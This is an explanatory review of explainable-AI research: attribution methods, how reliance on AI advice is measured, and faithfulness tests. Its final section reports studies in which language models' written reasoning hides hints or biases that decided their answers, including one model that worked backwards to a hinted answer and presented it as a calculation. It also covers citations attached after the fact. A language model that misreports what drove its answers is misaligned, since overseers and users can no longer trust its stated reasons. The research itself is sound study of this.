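# Do explanations that show a model's driving inputs improve trust and let experts correct the model?

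## The claim, and what it means to show the inputs behind an output

Many AI systems show their users which inputs most influenced an output. A program that scores loan applications may show one bar for income and another for missed payments. A program that grades photographs of the eye may colour the patches of retina that raised the grade, and a chatbot may add a sentence of reasons or a link to a source. The research field behind these displays is called explainable AI. It exists because the most accurate models for large datasets, including deep neural networks, are so complex that even experts struggle to explain a given output.

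Advocates of showing users the inputs that drive a model's output make two claims. The first is that users who see these inputs will trust the model when it is right and disregard it when it is wrong. The second is that experts such as doctors or loan officers will be able to correct the model when it uses inputs it should not.

### Where the claim comes from

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gave the claims about trust and correction the form they still have in machine learning. The paper introduced LIME, a method that explains single predictions of any classifier, meaning any model that sorts cases into classes. Its first example is a model that predicts flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and a doctor can use their knowledge of flu to decide whether to accept the prediction.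 To illustrate correction, the paper uses a case from earlier work in which a patient's ID number happened to predict the right class in both the training and validation data. Accuracy figures cannot expose this kind of accident, but a list of influential inputs that includes the ID number can. A developer can then remove the number and retrain the model. In the paper's best-known demonstration, explanations similarly show that a classifier tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture.

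A year later, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) made a similar case for neural networks in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. One of their examples is a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, a disease of the retina, from photographs. They argued that a doctor who can see which part of the image led to the grade can understand the model's strengths and weaknesses and compensate for them. The doctor makes this correction one patient at a time, without changing the model. Elsewhere, the paper treats faults in the model itself as a matter for developers. In a network that sorts questions by type, for example, highlighting the influential words showed that the network used "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question.

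The word "correct" can mean overruling a single output or changing the model. Overruling an output belongs with the question of trust, because it is a decision about whether to follow advice. The question of correction concerns changes to the model. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which reproduces part of the EU's AI Act, lists what the human overseers of a high-risk system must be able to do, including interpreting its output with the tools available and disregarding, overriding or reversing that output. The page also mentions a stop button, but no means of changing the model.

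The early papers are also unclear about whether the aim is more trust or better-placed trust. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, write that a correct interpretation "engenders appropriate user trust" and gives "insight into how a model may be improved". The word "appropriate" suggests that they mean better-placed trust. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a doctor who may reject a prediction, but they also count it as an advantage that explanations can make people accept more film recommendations, which is a gain only if the recommendations are good.

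Using explanations to correct models has since become its own area of research. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, describe understanding as the step before control: "once users understand, they can then provide feedback". The earliest framework they describe is EluciDebug, an email sorter that shows which words mark a message as work or private and lets the user raise or lower the weight of each word.

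### What an attribution is

Most of these displays rest on an attribution, which is a score for each input that gives its contribution to one output, or to the model's outputs in general. Sundararajan and colleagues define attribution for a model F and an input x, with parts x₁ to xₙ, by comparing x with a baseline x′, a second input that stands for the absence of whatever x contains. The attribution is a list of n numbers, where the i-th number is the contribution of xᵢ to the output F(x), relative to the baseline. For photographs, they suggest a black image as the baseline. A baseline is needed because crediting a cause always involves comparing what happened with what would have happened without it. Many methods also require the scores to add up to F(x) − F(x′), the whole difference between the two outputs.

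A local explanation covers one output, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all cases. Developers can build a global explanation by averaging the size of the local scores over a dataset, or by shuffling the values of one input among the cases and measuring how much the model's error grows. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) compares these and other methods. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that an input that matters a great deal overall may not matter for a particular patient, and one that matters for that patient may not matter much overall. They proposed a compromise in which the user looks at a handful of explained cases that together cover the important inputs.

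The display depends on the kind of input. Explanations show named features as bars, often green for inputs that push towards the output and red for those that push against it. They overlay a heatmap on images and colour the words in texts. The display usually leaves out part of the attribution. LIME, for instance, limits the number of words it shows because people can't take in hundreds of weights.

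Three methods of computing the scores will come up repeatedly. One of them, LIME, splits the input into units that a person can recognise, which are words in a text and patches of similar pixels in an image. It makes thousands of copies with random units removed and runs the model on each copy. It then fits a simple linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original, and uses the formula's coefficients as the scores. These scores describe the model only near this one case. Ribeiro and colleagues concede that there may be no faithful explanation of this form if the model is strongly non-linear even there.

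Integrated gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, uses the model's gradient: the rate at which the output changes as one input changes slightly. The gradient at the input itself can mislead. The output may have risen and then levelled off, which leaves a gradient of zero for an input that made all the difference. The method therefore moves in small steps along the straight line from the baseline to the input (20 to 300 steps are usually enough), averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies:

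contribution of xᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × average of ∂F/∂xᵢ along the line

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among the players of a cooperative game. When the players are a model's inputs, an input's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that input is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs. Lundberg and Lee based their method, SHAP, on this value. They proved that only Shapley values meet three requirements together: the scores add up to the output, a missing input scores zero, and an input's score never falls when the model changes to depend on it more. The proof assumes a definition of what it means for an input to be missing, and much of the difficulty lies in choosing that definition.

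### A worked example

A lender using a simple linear score might give every applicant 50 points, plus 4 for each 10,000 of yearly income, minus 10 for each missed payment. Someone who earns 60,000 and has missed two payments scores 50 + 24 − 20 = 54. The average applicant earns 40,000, has missed one payment, and scores 56. For a linear score like this one, each input's attribution is its weight times its distance from its baseline. Lundberg and Lee derive this rule using the average as the baseline and assuming that the inputs vary independently. Integrated gradients yields the same rule because the gradient of a linear formula is the same everywhere.

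- Income: 4 × (6 − 4) = +8
- Missed payments: −10 × (2 − 1) = −10

The scores add up to −2, which is the gap between 54 and 56. If the lender instead compares the applicant with a typical successful one, who earns 70,000, has missed no payments, and scores 78, income gets 4 × (6 − 7) = −4 and missed payments get −20. The income bar changes from green to red even though the model and the applicant are the same.

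Suppose a model outputs 1 if inputs A and B are both present and 0 otherwise, and both are present. Removing either input drops the output from 1 to 0, so crediting each input with the drop its removal causes gives a total credit of 2 for an output of 1. The Shapley value avoids this double counting by averaging what each input adds over the two orders in which they can be added. Whichever input is added first adds nothing and the other adds 1, so each averages one half. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through this case as the product of two numbers. They show that integrated gradients also gives each input one half if the baseline has neither input. If the baseline already has A, B gets all the credit.

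A second model outputs 1 if either A or B is present. In this model, removing only one input doesn't change the output, because the other is enough. The Shapley values are still one half each.

| How one assigns credit when both inputs are present | Model needs A and B | Model needs A or B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one input and measure the loss | A: 1, B: 1 | A: 0, B: 0 |
| Shapley value, baseline has neither input | A: ½, B: ½ | A: ½, B: ½ |
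| Shapley value, baseline already has A | A: 0, B: 1 | A: 0, B: 0 |

A user who sees two equal bars cannot tell which of the two models they describe. The difference matters a lot for correction, because if A is an input the model should ignore, deleting it eliminates the output in one model and changes nothing in the other.

Intuition gives limited guidance about which definition to prefer. Lundberg and colleagues told 34 online workers about a model that raised a patient's disease risk from an expected 20 to 80 when the patient had both fever and cough, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. Most often, people split the points equally, though some gave more to fever and a few gave more to cough. In other cases, the methods give different answers. For example, a model might output the smaller of two numbers, 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated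 gradients gives all the credit to the 1, because it alone sets the minimum, while the Shapley value again splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

When inputs are correlated, an explanation method must also define what it means for an input to be missing. Suppose A and B always occur together and the model reads only A. If the method replaces a missing B with its baseline value, B gets no credit. If it instead estimates the output without knowing B, B gets credit, because knowing B is as good as knowing A. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) object that Shapley methods can credit features the model never uses. They also argue that there are so many ways to apply the Shapley value, with such different results, that the uniqueness proof loses its meaning. A claim about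 "the driving input" therefore needs a definition of driving and a baseline.

### A language model's reasons and sources

Language model researchers also use "attribution" in a quite different sense. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) separates corroborative attribution, which identifies a source that supports an output, from contributive attribution, which identifies training material that influenced it. The links under a chatbot's answer are corroborative at best. Following one can show a reader whether the statement is right, but not whether the page helped produce it.

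*How Do LLMs Cite?* (van Dort and Heuss, 2026) gives a medical example. Someone asks about drug interactions, and the model answers from its training, then cites a document that happens to agree. The citation is correct, but the document did not influence the answer. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) use the term post-rationalization for answering first and attaching a source afterwards.

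A model's stated reason is text generated by the same process as its answer, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable*, and the model has no access to information about that process when it writes the reason. The reason can be plausible (fit what a person would expect) without being faithful (match what drove the output). A computed attribution can also be unfaithful, but it is based on measurements of the model, and its errors come from what the method measured or how roughly it measured it.

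Some methods compute attributions for language models. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, look for the parts of the supplied text that led a model to a particular statement. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, compare a stated reason with a measured influence. They have the model end its answer with a line headed "RELIED ON", which names the outside information behind the answer or gives "none". Then they withhold the information and sample four fresh answers. If the model originally gave the answer that the information pointed to, and gives it at most once in the four tries without it, the information counts as influential. If the model gives that answer three or four times, the information does not count, and if it does so twice, the case is left unscored. This is the removal test from the worked example, and it treats back-up inputs the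 same way, so a user's suggestion does not count when the model would have given that answer anyway.

### The five premises

For the claim to hold in full, five things must be true.

1. **The display is faithful.** The inputs it marks as important are the ones that drove the output, under a definition that suits what the user wants to do.
2. **The display makes reliance more accurate.** Users who see it do better at following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, taking the two together.
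3. **Users with domain knowledge notice when the model uses the wrong inputs.** Knowing medicine or lending is not quite enough. The user has to look at the display, and has to object to a bad input even when the output seems right.
4. **Developers can turn those objections into changes to the model.** A doctor's remark that an ID number has nothing to do with the disease is not yet something a training program can use.
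5. **Those changes improve the model.** The test is performance on held-out data, meaning cases that played no part in training the model or in choosing between versions of it. A model that loses one bad input may pick up another, or lose accuracy.

For experts to correct the model, four of these conditions must hold at once: the explanation must be faithful, the expert must notice the problem, the expert must have a workable way to change the model, and the change must improve it. If the explanation identifies the wrong input, even a good expert will try to fix the wrong thing. If each condition held independently in 80% of cases, all four would hold in only about 40%.

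Whether an explanation must be faithful to improve trust is debatable. Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that people treat a language model's reasons as arguments to weigh, whose value doesn't depend on revealing how the model reached its conclusion. A sound argument might help a doctor decide well even if it played no part in the output. But they also hold that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, so they still require faithfulness.

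## Trust, reliance and calibration: what would count as an improvement

A display of influential inputs may please people and raise their reported trust in the system without improving their decisions. To find out whether a display helps, researchers have to measure how people feel about the system separately from what they do with its advice.

The distinction between trust and reliance comes from research on autopilots and factory controls. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a machine or person will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on or accepting a recommendation, and it depends on more than trust. An operator may trust a controller but not use it because they have no time to switch it on or feel confident enough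 in their own skill. People can also rely on advice without trusting its source. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but decides that following the advice is still the best choice.

More trust is not in itself an improvement, as two of Lee and See's cases illustrate. When the automatic navigation on the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. More trust would not have helped there. It would have helped in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

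Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. They use a separate word, resolution, for how finely trust follows differences in the system's ability. Advice on single cases calls for both, so calibrated trust here means trust that is higher where the system is more likely to be right and lower where it is more likely to be wrong. Four further terms describe behaviour:

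- Over-reliance is following advice that is wrong.
- Under-reliance is rejecting advice that is right.
- The agreement rate is the share of cases with correct advice in which the user gives the AI's answer.
- The recovery rate is the share of cases with wrong advice in which the user nevertheless gives the correct answer.

### An example with 100 cases

A user decides 100 yes-or-no cases with advice from an AI that is right in 60 of them. The user works through the cases once without explanations and once with them.

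| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Follows correct advice (of 60) | 42 | 54 |
| Rejects correct advice: under-reliance | 18 | 6 |
| Overrules wrong advice (of 40) | 16 | 4 |
| Follows wrong advice: over-reliance | 24 | 36 |
| Agreement rate | 70% | 90% |
| Recovery rate | 40% | 10% |
| Correct decisions | 58 | 58 |

Accuracy is the same with and without explanations, but over-reliance is higher by half with them. Without explanations, the user follows 70% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice, which suggests a slight ability to tell them apart. With explanations, the user follows 90% of each, so that ability has disappeared. If the decisions are medical and the wrong advice is a false all-clear, the harm from twelve more errors may outweigh the benefit of twelve fewer needless doubts.

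Accuracy depends on the two rates and on how good the AI is:

accuracy = (AI's accuracy × agreement rate) + (AI's error rate × recovery rate)

In the example, the formula gives an accuracy of 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.58 without explanations and 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 with them. The formula also fits the results of *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), in which people answered logic questions from the American law school admission test with advice that was right 60% of the time. People who saw only the advice had an agreement rate of 62.5% and a recovery rate of 27.5%, which makes 48.5% accuracy. For people who also saw a language model's explanation, the rates were 89.2% and 47.5%, which makes 72.5%. A rise in both rates, as happened here, is an improvement however accurate the AI is.

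When one rate rises and the other falls, the effect on the user's accuracy depends on how often the AI is right. With the rates from the 100-case example, accuracy would fall from 55% to 50% if the AI were right half the time, but rise from 67% to 82% if it were right 90% of the time. An experimenter who chooses how often the advice is wrong can therefore get a loss, no change or a large gain from the same user behaviour.

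Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out the general relation between reliance and accuracy for yes-or-no decisions. If users cannot tell right advice from wrong, and the AI is right more than half the time, their expected accuracy rises steadily with the share of advice they follow but never exceeds the AI's own. The paper also imagines two explanations that would look equally good if judged only by accuracy, because each raises it from 50% to 60% with an AI that is right 70% of the time. One leads users to follow only 30% of the advice, all of it correct. The other leads them to follow 90%, and the 10% they reject is also all correct.

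The user in the 100-case example would have done better by accepting every recommendation, since the AI alone scores 60. Schoeffer and colleagues define complementarity as human involvement making decisions better than the AI's alone, and they warn that it can occur by luck in small samples. If an AI is right in 7 of 10 cases and a user randomly picks 7 of its recommendations to follow, the user has about an 18% chance of beating the AI.

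An experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) produced a milder version of the pattern in the example. Explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice they overrode fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, which could be chance. Overall "appropriate reliance" rose by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but the paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) defines "appropriate reliance" as the probability that someone matches a correct prediction or departs from a wrong one. That is the same as accuracy, which the explanations in the 100-case example did not change.

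### Hard cases for the definitions

Suppose an AI is right in 95 of 100 cases, and a user who would get 70 right alone accepts every recommendation. The user gets 95 right, with an agreement rate of 100% and a recovery rate of zero. Researchers disagree about whether this is appropriate reliance. Schemmer and colleagues cite earlier work proposing that operators who are right half the time should always rely on automation that is right 99% of the time. They accept this if the errors are random, because then nobody can spot them. If the errors follow a pattern, a person may learn to catch them and has a reason to judge each case. Their own definition of appropriate reliance requires the person and AI together to outperform either one alone, which is impossible if the person accepts every recommendation.

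Blindly following an AI that gives 95 right recommendations and five wrong ones can be sensible, but it isn't calibrated trust, because the user treats them all the same. If the user would have accepted every recommendation without an explanation, the explanation didn't improve the user's accuracy. And if the AI's accuracy falls to 60% on a different kind of case, the user's accuracy falls too.

When a decision has more than two possible answers, a person can reject wrong advice and still be wrong. Suppose a patient has ringworm, the AI diagnoses eczema, and the doctor rejects that diagnosis and settles on psoriasis. The doctor has not over-relied, because they rejected the advice, but has not recovered either, because recovery requires the correct answer. In such tasks, a recovery rate of 40% does not mean that people followed the wrong advice in the other 60% of cases. The accuracy formula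 still holds, since it counts only correct answers. But a researcher who records final decisions only as right or wrong will classify this doctor as over-reliant. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, describes a traditional coding scheme in which this happens.

Advice can also be right for a bad reason. The classifier that recognises wolves by the snow is right whenever the wolf is standing in snow. A user who sees the snow highlighted and rejects the correct answer "wolf" has under-relied and loses a point, while a user who accepts it gains one. But the user who objected has learned something true about the model, which will matter when it is shown a husky in snow. Lee and See distinguish trust based on a system's performance from trust based on its process (how it works) or its purpose. Agreement and recovery rates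 concern only performance. Objecting to the snow is a judgement about process, so an experiment has to record what users object to as well as which answers they give.

### Questionnaires and behaviour

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people about it. *Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) compared people's answers with their behaviour in an online experiment that 298 people completed. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office. They read the grades, exam record and background of 15 students and judged whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI advised them and was wrong about four of the students. About half the participants also saw the three inputs that best fitted the prediction, shown in green or red. Everyone filled in a trust questionnaire at the end.

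Reported trust correlated only weakly with the share of the AI's advice that people accepted (r = 0.25), accounting for about 6% of the variance. People who thought they knew the subject well reported more trust, but they did not rely on the AI any differently.

Schemmer and colleagues found that highlighting the words behind an AI's advice changed people's behaviour but not their reported trust. They asked 199 people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, and showed about half of them LIME highlights of the words that had influenced the AI. People whose first answer was wrong switched to correct advice 39% of the time with highlighting, compared with 30% without it. Average trust was 4.40 out of 7 with highlighting and 4.45 without. People who reported more trust were more willing to switch to correct advice but less able to resist wrong advice. A rise in trust scores can therefore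 accompany better decisions, worse ones or no change.

### What happens when people decide first

Behaviour is ambiguous too. When a user gives the same answer as the AI, the user may have followed the advice or may have known the answer already. Many researchers therefore have people answer once alone and again after seeing the advice. Only cases in which the first answer and the advice differ then count as tests of reliance, a restriction that *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) also adopts. Schemmer and colleagues built two measures on this design:

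- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the user ends up right.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the user stays right.

These measures distinguish people whom the AI persuaded from those who would have agreed with it anyway, but asking people to decide first changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people may stick to an answer they have already given. Spillner and colleagues cite two earlier experiments that suggested the same. In one, by Buçinca and colleagues, deciding first reduced over-reliance. In the other, veterinary radiologists who decided first agreed with the AI less often.

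Spillner and colleagues' own experiment had the opposite result. They had 146 participants decide first and showed the other 152 the advice immediately. Those who decided first accepted significantly more wrong advice. Spillner and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that people who had already put time into a case were more open to the AI's advice.

Deciding first also changed the effect of explanations on reported trust. Among people who decided first, average trust was 3.34 out of 5 with explanations and 3.20 without. Among people who saw the advice at once, it was 3.09 with explanations and 3.25 without. Explanations had no detectable effect on over-reliance in either arrangement. This is weak evidence about explanations in general, because the explanations came from simple rules, the simulated AI's errors had no pattern to discover, and the participants had nothing at stake. But it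 does mean a finding about explanations and trust from one arrangement may not hold in the other.

### How little agreement there is on measures

Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments since 2018 that measured appropriate reliance through behaviour, and kept 22 out of 729 search results. Ten used what the review calls the traditional view, which compares the advice with the final decision. Ten used the appropriateness view of Schemmer and colleagues, which adds the first answer. The remaining two used a "dominance" view, which concerns whether the AI's influence helped or harmed the user. The three views attach different labels to the same events:

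| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Traditional | Appropriateness | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Not counted | Beneficial reliance |

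A user who changes a wrong answer to follow correct advice has relied on it appropriately under the traditional view, but has "over-relied" in a way that benefits them under the dominance view.

Even when researchers use the same label, they may divide by different totals. Suppose the user in the 100-case example first answered alone, getting 36 of the 60 and 20 of the 40 right, then saw the advice with explanations and got 54 and 4 right. The user accepted wrong advice in 36 of 40 cases, so over-reliance is 90% on the traditional view. Schemmer and colleagues would count only the 20 cases where the user started out right and the advice was wrong. The user switched to the wrong answer in 16 of them, or 80%. An appendix to the review has a third formula, which divides those 16 cases by all 44 in which the user and the AI first disagreed, giving 36%.

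*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three tests that researchers might use for excessive reliance, and this user passes one and fails two:

- People accept more advice than the AI's accuracy warrants. The user accepts 90% from an AI that is right 60% of the time, which is excessive.
- People accept wrong advice more often than right advice. The user accepts 90% of each, which is not excessive.
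- People give up right answers for wrong advice more readily than they give up wrong answers for right advice. The user does so in 80% of cases against 75%, which is excessive.

That paper's study measured "intended reliance", people's stated willingness to rely on the system for later tasks. In Lee and See's terms, this is an intention, which may never turn into behaviour.

Of the 22 experiments in the review, 16 reported accuracy, the most common measure. Thirteen reported over-reliance and only eight under-reliance, so many could not have detected a fall in one that came with a rise in the other. Twenty had people decide before they saw the advice, and twenty tested people without relevant expertise. Raees and Papangelis counted seven experiments in which an intervention, such as an explanation or a second opinion, improved appropriate reliance, five in which it made it worse and six with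 no clear effect. Some of that disagreement may come from differences in how the experiments calculated reliance, since they did not share a measure.

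## Whether the displayed inputs are the ones that drove the output

An explanation is plausible if it fits what a person expects, and faithful if it shows what the model relied on. Suppose a classifier answers "wolf" because of the snow behind the animal. A heatmap over the wolf's face would be plausible but not faithful. A heatmap over the snow would be faithful, even though snow looks like a bad reason to answer "wolf". *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026) notes that Jacovi and Goldberg, who drew this distinction, argued that only faithfulness can be evaluated without human judgement.

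A faithful map is most useful for finding a model's faults when the map looks wrong. But nobody can tell whether a map is faithful by looking at it. Researchers have to change the input or the model and see what happens.

### Deleting inputs and scrambling the model

The most direct test is to delete or alter the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and run the model again. If the output barely moves, the ranking looks wrong. But this test can count against a correct ranking when inputs are redundant, as in the earlier model that needs A or B, where deleting either one alone changes nothing. The altered input may also be unlike anything in the training data, so a photograph with grey squares over it may get a different answer because it is unfamiliar, regardless of what the squares cover.

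A variant called "remove and retrain" deals with the strangeness of the altered inputs by deleting the top-ranked inputs from the training data and training the model again. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) points out that people who use explanations often have no access to the model, so they cannot retrain it. Retraining also produces a different model. If the original relied on a patient's ID number and the new one uses another input in its place, accuracy may not drop even though the explanation of the original was right.

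In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether a heatmap depends on the model at all. They replaced the learned weights of a network that recognises objects in photographs with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains what it learned should change too.

Maps from the plain gradient and from GradCAM, which uses gradients at a late layer of the network, changed when parts of the network were random. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values while tracing the gradient back through the network, stayed the same however much of the network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without a trained model.

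When Adebayo and colleagues randomised a network's layers one after another, the signs of the integrated-gradients scores were scrambled almost at once, but the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers. The outline survives because the formula multiplies the average gradient by the difference between the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, every black pixel therefore scores zero, whatever the network has learned. The researchers also trained networks on images with shuffled labels. These networks memorised the labels but did no better than chance on new images, yet their integrated-gradients maps still traced the shape of each handwritten digit. The researchers warn that an analyst could mistake such maps for legitimate ones.

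Later work makes it less certain which methods pass the randomisation test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. On these images guided backpropagation passed, highlighting the right object for the trained model and giving a visibly different map for a random one. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that methods which leave the gradients unmodified, including a version of SHAP, do respond to random weights. But passing doesn't show that a map marks the right inputs, because a map can change whenever the model changes and still mark the wrong ones. Good scores on other measures don't show it either, since *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) notes that some of the methods that failed the randomisation test had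 scored better on those measures.

### When methods disagree

Two explanation methods may explain the same output differently. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who use these methods at work. 22 of them said they almost always use several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. One data scientist had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

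To measure how often explanation methods disagree, the researchers applied LIME, SHAP and four gradient-based methods to models trained on four datasets. One dataset described criminal defendants with seven inputs, such as age and number of prior crimes. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders for several defendants. On news articles, most pairs of methods placed fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP picked almost the same patches (95% overlap among the top ones), while the pixel rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had almost no correlation (0.001).

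The researchers also showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was, and another third were that one explanation fit their intuition better. Many of the rest were that LIME and SHAP suit data in tables. Fourteen people said they had met such disagreements in their own work. Of these, seven used personal rules, such as a favourite algorithm, five had no way to decide, and two used a measure such as faithfulness. The paper's headline figure, that 86% of practitioners choose arbitrarily or don't know how to choose, is therefore based on 12 of these 14 people.

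A developer who chooses between maps by intuition is choosing the one that looks more plausible, so they will tend to keep the map that highlights the wolf's face and discard the one that highlights the snow.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree on them. Agreement is convenient, but it isn't evidence that the explanations are faithful to the model. Guided backpropagation, for example, agrees quite well with an edge detector, which doesn't use the model at all.

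### One applicant, five sets of scores

Methods can also disagree without any of them making an error, because they define a missing input differently. Suppose a lender's model gives 100 points to applicants with a high income and 0 to everyone else, and ignores their postcode. Half of all applicants have a high income and half live in a wealthy postcode. The two go together: 90% of applicants have both or neither. An applicant with both scores 100, which is 50 above average. The Shapley values depend on what replaces an input when the method leaves it out:

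| What replaces a missing input | Income | Postcode |
|---|---|---|
| A random applicant's value | +50 | 0 |
| An estimate from the other input | +30 | +20 |
| The same estimate, if income and postcode always matched | +25 | +25 |
| The value of an applicant with neither | +100 | 0 |
| The value of an applicant with a high income but a poor postcode | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, the best estimate of the score is 50 when neither input is known and 90 when only the postcode is known. Income brings the estimate to 100 in either order, so it adds 50 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes after the postcode, an average of 30. Postcode adds 40 points if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, an average of 20.

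A loan officer who saw +20 for postcode might reasonably object that the model discriminates by neighbourhood. But the model does not use postcode, so removing it from the inputs would change no one's score. The 20 points measure how much a person could learn about the score from the postcode alone. An officer who saw the last row would conclude that income made no difference, which is true only in comparison with someone who also has a high income.

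### What the impossibility theorem rules out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a limit on a family of methods that includes SHAP and integrated gradients. Two properties define the family. The scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output on the baseline (completeness). If the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input gets the score it would get if its function were the whole model (linearity).

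The difficulty arises even in a model with a single input. Suppose one lender's score rises from 0 at no income to a peak of 80 at 50,000, then falls through 70 at 60,000. Another lender's score climbs steadily from 0 at no income, passing 70 at 60,000. With zero income as the baseline, completeness requires an attribution of +70 in both models for an applicant earning 60,000. Yet earning a little more would lower the applicant's score at the first lender and raise it at the second.

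The theorem extends this to models with many inputs, under two assumptions. The baseline must include values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. The range of possible models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour near the case with straight-line pieces further away, which ordinary neural networks can do. Then, for any behaviour near the case and any score, some model has both. So no rule based only on the score is guaranteed to distinguish "rising" from "falling", or "sensitive to this input" from "insensitive", better than a guess that ignores the model.

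This result is about guarantees, and the methods might do better on the models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this with neural networks on eight standard datasets. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and compared the model's response with the attribution. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images. The image experiment treated each pixel as a separate input and did not test regions. This makes its result less worrying for a doctor, who wants to know whether a region of the retina matters.

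Despite the theorem, some questions about a model's behaviour can still be answered. If the model is linear, all these methods recover its behaviour. For a tiny change to the input, the gradient shows how the output would change. For larger changes, a developer can run the model many times with the input altered. In one of the paper's examples, a developer wants to know whether a model responds to a watermark in ten pixels of an X-ray. About 20,000 runs would detect a response more than 90% of the time with no false alarms, if there is a known limit on how sharply the output can change.

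### Why a stated reason can leave out what decided the answer

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text doesn't have to mention the input that decided the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model worked backwards, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 because it led to 4, but to a reader the text would have looked like a calculation.

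Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested whether models' written reasoning drove their answers. They added mistakes to the reasoning or paraphrased it, and checked whether the answer changed. The answers depended heavily on the reasoning in some tasks and very little in others.

Hint experiments test whether a model's stated reasoning leaves out an input that affected its answer. Researchers ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint that points to one option. If the model switches to that option when the hint is present, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023. In one version, they reordered the answer options to favour one position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern, but their explanations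 never mentioned it, according to *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*.

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the exercise with models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answer 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time, according to Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*. Young then tested 12 models with downloadable weights on 498 questions, always with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged them in 69.7% of these. The rate for individual models ran from 39.7% to 89.9%, and it depended a great deal on the hint:

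| Hint | Share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question lists this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone got this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

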